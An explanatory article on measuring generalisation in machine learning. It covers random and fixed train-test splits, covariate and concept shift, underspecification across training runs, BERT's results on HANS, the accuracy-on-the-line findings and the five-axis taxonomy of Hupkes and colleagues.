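# Measuring compositional, structural and robustness generalisation in machine learning, and why held-out test sets are not enough

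## Held-out test sets, distribution shift and the types of generalisation

Generalisation is a model's ability to do well on inputs that were not in its training data. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input x, such as a sentence or a photograph, and returns an output, such as a translation or the name of an object. During training, a program runs the model on many examples, each an input x paired with a correct output y, and adjusts the parameters step by step to bring the model's outputs closer to the correct ones.

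Good results on the training examples are weak evidence of learning, since a model with enough parameters can memorise the answers. Researchers therefore usually shuffle a single dataset, train the model on the larger part (often about 80%) and score it on examples from the rest. These examples are called the held-out test set, and dividing the data this way is called a random train-test split.

The reasoning behind the train-test split assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that no example affects which others turn up, and "identically distributed" means that all the examples, training and test alike, come from the same probability distribution. If both hold, the test score estimates how the model would do on further examples from the same source. According to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and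 colleagues, 2022), researchers in natural language processing (NLP) for decades commonly required only that test data differ from the training data, and a random split usually met that requirement.

### How the split became the standard test, and why doubts arose

Benchmarks, shared datasets on which researchers rank their models, appeared in the late 1950s but became popular only in the late 1980s, according to *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Funding was a major reason for the change in speech and language research. By the mid-1980s, many agencies were wary of artificial intelligence because its results had often fallen short of what was promised. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, proposed stricter evaluation on shared data to address this. An early product of his programme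 was TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech whose first version came out in December 1988, already divided into training and test data (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021, *fairness and machine learning*). The practice then spread quickly through computational linguistics, where evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later, according to Church and Hestness (2019) in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*.

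Some held-out sets came from a fixed split rather than a random one. For part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, researchers long split Wall Street Journal text the same way, with sections 00–18 for training, 19–21 for tuning and 22–24 for testing. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, retrained six taggers on twenty random splits of the same text and found slightly higher accuracy than on the fixed one. They suspect that shuffling individual sentences made the test easier. Sentences from one article are hardly independent of each other, and a random split puts some of them in training and some in the test set. For example, under the fixed split the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training document and once in the whole test set, whereas a shuffle tends to spread such clusters over both. Hupkes and colleagues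 cite this study for the opposite result, much lower accuracy on random splits.

Scores on held-out data climbed for years. Hupkes and colleagues cite parsing (recovering a sentence's grammatical structure), where results on one standard corpus rose from just over 80% in the late 1990s to 96%. By late 2019, the language model T5 averaged 88.9% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, against 89.8% for untrained human annotators. Yet researchers who wrote their own test sentences kept finding elementary mistakes in models with similarly high scores.

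Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, explains how both can be true. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. To build one large dataset, researchers paid crowdworkers to write a contradiction for a given sentence, and many workers just inserted "not". The word became a good predictor of the answer "contradiction", and models learned to rely on it. The rule is wrong, because "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping". But a random split puts the same pattern in the test set, so a model that has learned the rule scores higher.

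*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) compared several ways of splitting data across a range of language tasks and found that random splits consistently overestimated performance on new samples. Splits chosen to be difficult gave more accurate estimates, but these were often still too high. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that no single way of splitting is right and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Choosing a split requires a way to describe how test data can differ from training data.

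### Four relations between training and test data

Write p(x,y) for the joint distribution of inputs and outputs: how probable it is that an example consists of this input together with this correct output. It factors into two parts:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), is the probability of each input. The second, p(y|x), is the probability that each output is correct given the input, and in that sense it describes the task. Either factor, both or neither can change between training and test, which gives four possibilities.

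| Relation | p(x) | p(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | same | same |
| Covariate shift | changes | same |
| Concept shift | same | changes |
| Full shift | changes | changes |

Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same probability distribution as the training data (the first row) and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one (the other three). Whether a test set is out-of-distribution therefore depends on what a particular model was trained on, which the evaluator often does not know for models trained on huge crawls of the web.

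Handwritten digits illustrate the first two rows. Barocas and colleagues recount that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a digit collection in which Census Bureau employees had written the training examples and high school students the test examples. The two groups write digits differently, so p(x) changes. An image of a 7 is still a 7 whoever wrote it, so p(y|x) stays the same. This is called covariate shift because statisticians call input variables "covariates". The researchers who later built the MNIST dataset from this collection removed the shift by mixing the two sources and splitting them again.

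Hupkes and colleagues illustrate concept shift with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review, so the same input has opposite labels. The phrase on its own illustrates only a change in p(y|x). Moving a model from software reviews to mascara reviews also changes the vocabulary, with lashes and brushes in place of crashes and updates, so both p(x) and p(y|x) change and the move is a full shift.

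Real changes of subject often mix covariate shift and concept shift, and the label a study uses is partly a convention. When Hupkes and colleagues classified published experiments, they counted a change of subject as covariate shift if the underlying task stayed the same, unless the study specified otherwise. The label also depends on what counts as the input. Suppose every review begins with a tag naming the product. Then "mascara: it doesn't run" and "software: it doesn't run" are different inputs, each with one stable answer. The concept shift becomes a covariate shift, or no shift at all if both tags occur in the same proportions in the training and test data.

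Researchers seldom use pure concept shift to test generalisation. If the same input has one correct answer in training and a contradictory one in the test, it is unclear what a model that generalises well should do. Covariate shift avoids this problem because the task stays the same and only the inputs change. Hupkes and colleagues found that it was the most common shift in out-of-distribution research.

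The term "label shift" has two meanings. Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in p(y|x), while noting that others call this concept shift. Elsewhere it commonly means that the proportions of the outputs, p(y), change while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each output, stays the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses this second sense and lists label shift separately from concept shift. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) illustrates the second sense with a disease that becomes more or less common while its symptoms stay the same.

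An example with invented figures shows how much the difference matters. Suppose 90% of people with influenza have a fever and 10% of people without it do. If 5% of patients have influenza, a patient with a fever has it with probability 0.045/0.14, or about 32%. If an epidemic raises the share of infected patients to 20%, the probability becomes 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. Influenza causes fever as often as before, but fever is now more common among patients (26% against 14%) and is stronger evidence of influenza. Many statisticians would call this label shift, but in the table's terms it is a full shift. "Concept shift" is the safer name for a change in p(y|x), and it is in current use, for instance in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026).

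### Compositional, structural and robustness generalisation

The four relations describe data. They leave open which ability a test is meant to measure, and for that researchers use a second vocabulary.

Compositional generalisation is giving the correct output for new combinations of elements already learned. Suppose a model has learned to find red cups and blue bowls in pictures. To find a red bowl, which never occurred in training, it has to combine a known colour with a known object.

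Structural generalisation means handling new grammatical or word-form structures correctly, whether or not the model can interpret them. Psychologists have long tested people for it with made-up words. For example, a speaker can give the plural of "wug" as "wugs" without knowing what a wug is. Structural tests suit language models, which take in and produce only text, because they don't require checking meaning. Compositional tests need an output that is distinct from the input, such as a translation or an action, and in 2022 Hupkes and colleagues considered it an open question how to run them on a plain language model.

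Robustness generalisation means solving a task without relying on accidental regularities in the training data. These regularities, called spurious correlations or shortcuts, are features that predict the answer in the training data but are not part of the task. The inference model that answers "contradiction" whenever the input contains "not" is relying on one. The GenBench website, which accompanies the work of Hupkes and colleagues, describes robustness more broadly, as coping with different input distributions that represent the same task. Under that definition, nearly every covariate-shift test would be a robustness test, so the narrower definition, which the paper itself uses, is more informative.

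Tests with the same kind of shift can measure different abilities. Hupkes and colleagues class both COGS and HANS as covariate-shift tests, but COGS tests for compositional generalisation, while HANS contains inference examples on which known shortcuts give the wrong answer. A claim about generalisation therefore has to specify both the ability and the shift.

In the taxonomy of Hupkes and colleagues, an axis is one of five respects in which studies differ. Compositional, structural and robustness generalisation are values on one of these axes, the type of generalisation, which also includes generalisation across tasks, languages and domains. People sometimes loosely call the three abilities "axes" themselves, as if a model had a position along each.

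### Policies and rollouts

So far, each input has come from a fixed list. A policy, however, is a model that chooses actions from observations, so its outputs affect its later inputs. For example, a policy might control a robot arm that has been instructed to put a cup on a shelf. The policy receives a camera image and the instruction, and returns a small movement. The arm moves, the camera takes another image, and the cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times. If the gripper knocks the cup sideways, every later image shows the cup in its new place. One complete attempt at the task is a rollout, which the evaluator scores as a success or a failure.

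This feedback limits what an evaluator can control. An evaluator can test two digit classifiers on the same ten thousand images, but can fix only the starting conditions when testing two policies. After the first movement, p(x) depends partly on the policy, so two policies that start from the same position soon receive different images. A small error may even move the arm into a position that no training example contains, so a policy can receive out-of-distribution inputs even if nobody has changed anything in the room.

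The distinction between covariate and concept shift is also harder to apply. Dimming the lights looks like covariate shift, because the images get darker but the correct movement stays the same. Moving the camera also changes the images, but it can change the correct response to a given image too. A cup that appears in the middle of the picture is now in a different place relative to the arm, so the movement that used to reach it will miss.

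## What a held-out score shows and what it leaves open

A held-out score is an estimate from a sample. Let p be the probability that a model gives the correct output for a new example from the test distribution, and let p̂ be the proportion of the n test examples that it got right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often the two can be far apart. If the examples are independent, the probability of a gap of t or more satisfies

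P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t:

t = √(ln 40 / 2n)

With 10,000 examples, t is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. So if a model scores 90% on 10,000 held-out examples, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its accuracy on the distribution they came from is between 88.6% and 91.4%. With 1,000 examples, the margin is 4.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

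The inequality holds for every model and every distribution, so it is conservative. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses an exact calculation for right-or-wrong outcomes and gets a margin of at most 1 percentage point for 10,000 examples.

Both calculations are valid only if the examples are independent. Suppose the 10,000 test images show only 500 objects, each photographed twenty times from nearly the same angle. The set then holds little more information than 500 independent images, for which the margin is 6.1 points.

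The evaluator must also not have used the test set to choose the model, because the best of many scores is partly luck. If an evaluator fixes 1,000 models in advance, tests them all and reports the best score, the same inequality still gives a margin of 2.3 points, because the margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models. But this correction doesn't apply when a researcher looks at a score, changes the model and tests again, because each later model then depends on the test set.

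### Two rules with the same perfect score

However narrow the margin, p describes accuracy on one distribution only. Suppose a model has to sort pictures by shape, with circles in class A and squares in class B, and every circle in the collection happens to be red and every square blue. After a random split, two rules fit the training and test data equally well:

| Picture | In the collection? | Correct class | Shape rule | Colour rule |
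|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | yes | A | A | A |
| Blue square | yes | B | B | B |
| Red square | no | B | B | A |
| Blue circle | no | A | A | B |

Both rules score 100% on the held-out set. Hoeffding's inequality applies to both, and its conclusion is correct, because each rule will also be right about nearly all further pictures from that source. If an evaluator samples all four kinds of picture equally often, the shape rule still scores 100% and the colour rule drops to 50%, which is chance. The colour rule scores 0% on red squares and blue circles alone.

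Collecting a million more red circles and blue squares would not help distinguish a shape rule from a colour rule. Shape is the right rule because of the task the evaluator has in mind, not because of anything in the data.

A held-out score penalises a shortcut to the extent that the shortcut fails in the source data. If 5% of the pictures broke the pattern, the colour rule would score about 95% and the shape rule 100%, and a large enough test set would separate them. In other cases the shortcut raises the score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph lacks. A model therefore has to use the ink to get the best possible held-out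 score, but there would be no ink when the model is used to help make the diagnosis.

### Underspecification

Most of the paper by D'Amour and colleagues is about ties like the one between colour and shape. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same held-out performance. These models may behave quite differently on other data, and which one a developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices.

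Their simplest example is a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and under 5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data, the starting guess for D determined the forecast.

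They then looked for the same effect in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ImageNet's own test images, the copies averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The effect depended on the type of change, and on brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test images showed no clear correlation with its score under any of these changes, as every 95% interval for the correlations included zero.

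Pretraining, which means training first on a larger and more general dataset, did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues took a bigger model pretrained on about 300 million images and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet in 30 separate runs. Accuracy rose to 86.2%, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The spread on pixelated images shrank to 0.8 points, but on low-contrast images it was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

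Their medical evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. There were only 287 such images, though a statistical test suggested that the small number did not fully explain the difference (p = 0.007). For a model that classifies skin conditions, they tested the variation within each of four skin types. Chance was an unlikely explanation for only one type (p = 0.03), and they call this result exploratory.

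### One hundred runs of BERT

The widest differences came from language. BERT is a pretrained language model that Google released in 2018. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset. The runs started from the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the initial parameters of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

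They scored each run on 9,815 held-out MNLI examples and then on HANS, a challenge set on which known shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. It fails when the subject and object swap places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives the accuracy of the 100 runs on MNLI and on four kinds of HANS example where this shortcut fails. Random guessing would score 50% on HANS.

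| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| HANS, conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| HANS, passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On MNLI the best and worst runs were 1.2 points apart, which is less than the Hoeffding margin for a set of that size. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI examples, and all 100 runs were wrong on the same 526 examples. A reader could not tell from these figures that one run would get two thirds of the swapped sentences right and another would get none right.

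The passive row shows a failure shared by every run. "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not entail "the student stopped the doctor", yet no run got more than 4% of such examples right. A single run would have been representative here but not for swapped sentences, and a researcher who had trained BERT only once could not have known which results varied between runs. McCoy and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating several training runs before drawing conclusions about a type of model. Their experiment may understate the variation because they never repeated the pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues later repeated pretraining with a larger BERT and found that results on tests of this kind also depended on the pretraining seed.

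Later work suggests that the runs had settled on distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' finding that, among the same 100 models, those that did relatively well on HANS's word-overlap examples and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. The loss landscape is the surface that gives the training error for every setting of the parameters.

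Choosing the run with the best held-out score is a poor remedy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase-recognition task. The top 15% of runs on one held-out set beat the average by only 0.09 points on another, so nearly all of their apparent advantage was luck with the first set's examples. For the larger version of BERT, the differences between runs were mostly real. Even then, the ranking reflects performance on the same distribution and is no evidence of how the runs would do on HANS.

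### Fixed splits and reused test sets

Luck with particular examples also affects comparisons between systems. Gorman and Bedrick compared part-of-speech taggers and found that the Stanford tagger scored 97.35% on the fixed split, while LAPOS, an older tagger, scored 97.22%. The difference was statistically significant. But over the twenty random splits, the Stanford tagger was significantly better only once and scored lower twice. On a re-annotated version of much of the text, it was never significantly better and scored lower on fourteen of twenty splits.

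Most of the other comparisons between taggers with neighbouring scores held up. Gorman and Bedrick also used a strict significance threshold to account for running many tests, so one significant result in twenty does not prove the two taggers equal. Even so, the result shows that a lead of 0.13 points on one fixed split is weak evidence of a better method. Repeating the comparison on new splits guards against a lucky split, but the training and test data remain just as similar as before.

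Another danger is that models may become fitted to the particular images in a fixed test set, because researchers use the same set repeatedly. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against ImageNet and the smaller image collection CIFAR-10 for almost a decade. To check whether models had become fitted to those test images, Recht and colleagues built new test sets, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They took images from the original sources, Flickr for ImageNet and a collection called Tiny Images for CIFAR-10, and followed the original selection and labelling procedures as closely as they could.

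Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Write L for a model's error rate, S and D for the original test set and its distribution, and S′ and D′ for the new ones. The change then splits into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of reusing the test set, or how much lower the error is on the familiar test images than on the distribution they came from. The middle bracket is the effect of any difference between the two distributions. The last bracket is sampling error on the new test set. With 10,000 images, this is at most about one point, so it can't explain an eleven-point drop.

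Comparing a series of models can show whether a drop in accuracy on a new test set comes from reuse of the old one or from a difference in distribution, which a single model's score cannot. If reuse were the cause, later models should lose more, because they were developed after longer tuning on the same images. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. On ImageNet, the accuracy of AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while that of the best model in 2018 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

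The remaining explanation is a difference in distribution between the original and new test sets. Recht and colleagues could recover almost exactly the original ImageNet accuracies by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, so a slight difference in how people select images can change accuracy by more than ten points. The result is reassuring about reusing test sets, at least for these two image benchmarks, but less reassuring about the scores themselves, since even a careful attempt to reproduce the distribution produced a different one.

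Training directly on the test questions is the extreme form of reuse, and sometimes it raises the test score no more than training on the training questions does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward for its answers. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 68.8% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, before this training. Its score on the test questions was 74.04% after training on the training questions and 74.00% after training on the test questions. With supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate given answers, the scores were much further apart, at 42.0% after training on worked solutions to the training questions and 64.2% after training on the test questions.

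Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen questions no longer suffice to measure generalisation in models trained by reinforcement learning. A gap of zero is also what one would hope for from a method that generalises well within a distribution, so the held-out score itself was not misleading. The trouble is that it hid differences elsewhere. When they trained five models on problems of five difficulty levels, the models' average scores across all levels were nearly identical, yet those trained on easy problems did much worse on hard ones. (If test questions leak into the training data by accident, the problem is different, and a later section deals with it.)

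### Accuracy on the line

There is still a good case for relying on held-out scores. In Recht and colleagues' experiment, the new scores were lower but almost perfectly predictable from the old ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general this is in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its held-out accuracy. In many cases the points lay close to a straight line.

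To see the line clearly, they rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The step from 98% to 99% therefore takes up more of the axis than the step from 50% to 51%. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version, R² was 0.997. The fit was nearly as close under a much larger shift, in which they trained 162 models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and measured their accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018 in the worst-performing region of the world. There, R² was 0.984. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed its position along the line but rarely moved it off the line.

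Where such a line exists, a developer can usually find the best model for shifted data by picking the one with the best held-out score. But the developer can't tell in advance how far accuracy will drop, because the line's slope and position vary between shifts, and finding them normally takes labelled examples from the shifted distribution. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree with each other also does, with the same slope and intercept. Agreement can be computed without labels, so unlabelled shifted data are enough to estimate accuracy.

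These findings don't contradict the experiments on underspecification, because the two studies compared different kinds of model collections. Miller and colleagues compared models whose held-out accuracy varied widely, and over a wide range the better models did better on both tests. The models that D'Amour and colleagues compared had practically the same held-out accuracy. A line can fit a whole collection well and still be useless for choosing between two models with the same held-out accuracy.

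A simple mathematical model shows what the line depends on. Miller and colleagues consider two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, whose inputs form round normal clouds centred on μ and −μ with standard deviation σ. The shift changes the centre and the spread:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

Here α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers and Δ is a random direction. For a linear classifier that does not depend on Δ, they prove that

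Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy)

This approximation becomes more accurate as the number of input dimensions grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any particular classifier's direction. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% held-out accuracy should get about 81.5% on shifted data, and one with 99% should get about 94.8%.

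The proof requires Δ to be unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. If an adversary who knows the classifiers picks Δ, the line can disappear. It can also disappear without an adversary when a shift reverses a shortcut, such as the colour in the toy example, because the shift changes the feature that some of the models rely on.

### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. The most striking was Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in tissue images and the shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

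Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in real pictures, R² rose to 0.93. This fits the mathematical model, in which the line holds when the spread is rescaled uniformly but not when its shape changes. Pretrained models can also follow a different line from models trained from scratch, as they did on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar camera traps.

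Even where the line fits, it may be weak evidence about shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks show the line because their shifted test sets do not contain the changes in spurious correlations that would do harm. If they are right, a benchmark that shows a clean line is a poor test of robustness to shortcuts. Their argument disputes an earlier interpretation by some researchers, who took the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Those researchers reasoned that a model that gained held-out accuracy through a shortcut should lose accuracy once the shortcut failed.

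Averaging can also hide the harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. The training images came from four collections and the shifted test images from a fifth. Over all the shifted images, held-out and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers used an optimisation program to search for a large group of shifted images with the lowest possible correlation. On a group of 55,000 images, 77% of the shifted images, the correlation was −0.60, so models with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse on them.

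The overall trend can be positive even though it is negative for three quarters of the images, because a large gain on the smaller group can outweigh a small loss on the larger one. As an invented example, suppose the larger group contains 77% of the images and the smaller group 23%. If a weaker model has 80% accuracy on the larger group and 40% on the smaller, and a stronger model has 78% and 70%, overall accuracy rises from about 71% to 76%.

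The program searched for a negative correlation, so finding one is less surprising than it would be in a group defined beforehand. Several checks suggest that the result is not just an accident of the search. The researchers chose the images using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. Random groups of images kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had only a weak one, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. In wildlife photographs, the selected images tended to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras, while the rejected ones looked more like the training data. The size of the effect varied a lot between datasets, and in one collection of drawings the largest group with a clearly negative correlation was only 6% of the images. The researchers also became more cautious about how general the finding is.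 In the preprint, they wrote that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of averaging, but in the published version they changed this to "can be".

Mislabelled or otherwise noisy data can have a similar effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noise combined with nuisance features (inputs irrelevant to the task) can be enough to make the correlation negative. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on the error on shifted data, which shows how much noise and what kind of nuisance features make that error large.

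Methods that predict accuracy on shifted data without labels have trouble in the same cases. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared such methods, found that they failed when the test data contained subgroups defined by a strong spurious correlation. As a check, the researchers applied five of the methods to the separate object categories of an image collection, which are subgroups without such a correlation. The predicted and actual rankings of models then agreed fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) likewise found that agreement between models matched accuracy almost perfectly when there was no spurious correlation.

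An evaluator can therefore use the line to choose between models that differ clearly in held-out accuracy, provided others have already measured a line for that kind of shift. The line helps little when the models have nearly equal scores, or when the new data may lack a shortcut present in the training data. Relying on it is also risky when poor results for one group, such as patients with a particular condition, would matter even if the average was good.

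### What the held-out score is still needed for

Sometimes a model will only be used on data from the same distribution as its test set. Suppose an archive has two million scanned pages, labels a random sample of them, trains a model on part of the sample and tests it on the rest, then runs it on the unlabelled pages. Those pages come from the same distribution as the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the likely gap between the test score and the model's expected accuracy on them. If the model relies on a shortcut that works throughout the archive, the shortcut does no harm in this use.

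When the data will change, the held-out score is the baseline for interpreting the score on shifted data. If a model scores 62% on held-out data and 60% on a shifted test, it never learned the task well and the shift made little difference. If it scores 95% on held-out data and 60% on the shifted test, most of what it learned did not carry over. These cases need different remedies, and the shifted score alone doesn't distinguish them.

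Held-out scores also make comparisons between training runs interpretable. D'Amour and colleagues checked that their copies of a model had nearly equal held-out accuracy before comparing them on shifted data. Without that check, a run that did badly on pixelated images might have been a worse classifier overall.

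## Stating the claim: the taxonomy of Hupkes and colleagues

The sentence "this model generalises" is too vague to check. Hupkes and colleagues designed their taxonomy so that researchers could state what a generalisation test can show, and so that readers could compare tests from different papers. It has five axes, and each experiment gets a value on every one. (The table uses "concept shift" for what they call label shift.)

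| Axis | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why run the test? | practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness |
| Generalisation type | Which ability is at issue? | compositional, structural, cross-task, cross-language, cross-domain, robustness |
| Shift type | What differs between the distributions? | covariate, concept, full, multiple, assumed |
| Shift source | How did the difference arise? | natural, partitioned natural, generated, fully generated |
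| Shift locus | Between which stages does it lie? | train–test, fine-tune train–test, pretrain–train, pretrain–test, multiple |

### Motivation and generalisation type

A practical study aims to find out where people can use a model, or how to improve it. For example, researchers may test whether a translation model trained on edited text also translates noisy online posts well. The result is useful to the extent that the test posts resemble the ones people will later want to translate.

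Cognitive studies start from an interest in the human mind. Some use human generalisation as the standard for models, because people learn from less data and easily recombine what they know. Others use models to form hypotheses about how people generalise, without trying to improve the models.

An intrinsic study tests whether a model has learned the task in the way its developers intended. Failure on new data is evidence that it has not, but success is weaker evidence that it has, because the model may rely on a shortcut that also works on the test data.

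Fairness studies compare results across groups of people, or across languages with little available data. An average score doesn't show these differences, so the studies need a score for each group or language. Hupkes and colleagues also include some work on efficiency in this category, because more people can use a model that needs less data and computing power.

An experiment can answer one of these questions and leave the others open. If a model fails on new combinations of commands in a small invented language, that is direct evidence that it did not learn the language's rules, but weak evidence about how it would handle customers' requests in English.

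On the second axis, compositional, structural and robustness generalisation have the meanings given earlier. The other three types concern a change of task, language or domain. Researchers used to test cross-task generalisation by training one model on several tasks at once to see whether learning one helped with another. They then began to pretrain a model on general text and fine-tune it for each task, and later to give a pretrained model only an instruction and perhaps a few examples. They typically score a fine-tuned model on a random split, so a cross-task study may not test generalisation within any single task.

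In a typical cross-language test, researchers fine-tune a multilingual model on labelled English examples and score it in other languages. One such study found that a multilingual version of BERT transferred well between languages with different scripts but had systematic trouble when word order differed, as between English and Japanese. Cross-domain tests change the topic, genre, style or period of the texts, though "domain" has no precise definition.

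The type of generalisation being claimed determines what a researcher has to know about the training data. A compositional claim requires that every part occurred in training and that the tested combination did not. A cross-domain claim requires only that the training and test sources differ in a way that matters to the reader.

### Shift type

Under covariate shift, an evaluator can count each wrong answer as a failure to generalise. Under concept shift, researchers usually fine-tune the model again or add a tag to the input, as with the product reviews, and the score then measures how well the model adapts. A full shift does not always require more fine-tuning or a tag, because the new inputs may never have appeared in training with a different answer.

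Hupkes and colleagues added two values for studies that did not fit. "Multiple shifts" covers experiments where more than one pair of distributions differs, such as when the fine-tuning data differ from both the pretraining data and the test data.

"Assumed shift" covers studies whose authors assert a difference between training and test data without checking it. In some studies, general knowledge of language makes the difference plausible. In others, the developer has not released the training data, as with many of the models tested on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Sometimes the authors had the data but published no extensive analysis of it. Until someone checks how the training and test data are related (a later section explains how), the score shows only how the model did on those questions. The GenBench website describes the category as "hopefully" temporary.

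### Shift source and the partition rule

The fourth axis has a formal definition. Imagine a base distribution p(x, y, τ) over all the data in an experiment, where τ is some property of each example, such as its length or date. A partition rule f takes the value of τ and returns true or false. One rule selects the training data and another the test data:

p_train(x, y) = p(x, y | f_train(τ) = true)

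p_test(x, y) = p(x, y | f_test(τ) = true)

For example, let τ be the number of words in a sentence. If f_train is true up to 20 words and f_test is true above 20, the experiment tests generalisation to longer sentences. In a random split, τ is a random number unrelated to the example, so the training and test distributions both equal the base distribution and there is no shift.

The rule also helps to predict the type of shift. If a program can compute τ from the input x alone, then x already determines whether f is true, and

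p(y | x, f(τ) = true) = p(y | x)

for every x that the rule admits. A split by sentence length is therefore a covariate shift. If x does not reveal τ, p(y|x) can change too, as it does for "it doesn't run" when τ is the product under review.

The four sources differ in how much of this a researcher controls.

| Source | Chooses the data? | Chooses the rule? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | no | no | train on one inference dataset, test on another |
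| Partitioned natural | no | yes | move a corpus's long sentences to the test set |
| Generated | on one side | yes | train on MNLI, test on HANS |
| Fully generated | yes | yes | COGS, whose sentences come from a grammar |

Natural shifts give the most direct evidence about practical use, but two natural datasets differ in many ways, so a drop in accuracy has many possible causes. Partitioning data by one property, such as sentence length, only partly isolates it, since long sentences also tend to have more clauses and more rare words. Generated test data let a researcher target a particular shortcut, but a model may fail simply because the sentences look odd. Fully generated data allow the most precise control but provide the least evidence about ordinary language.

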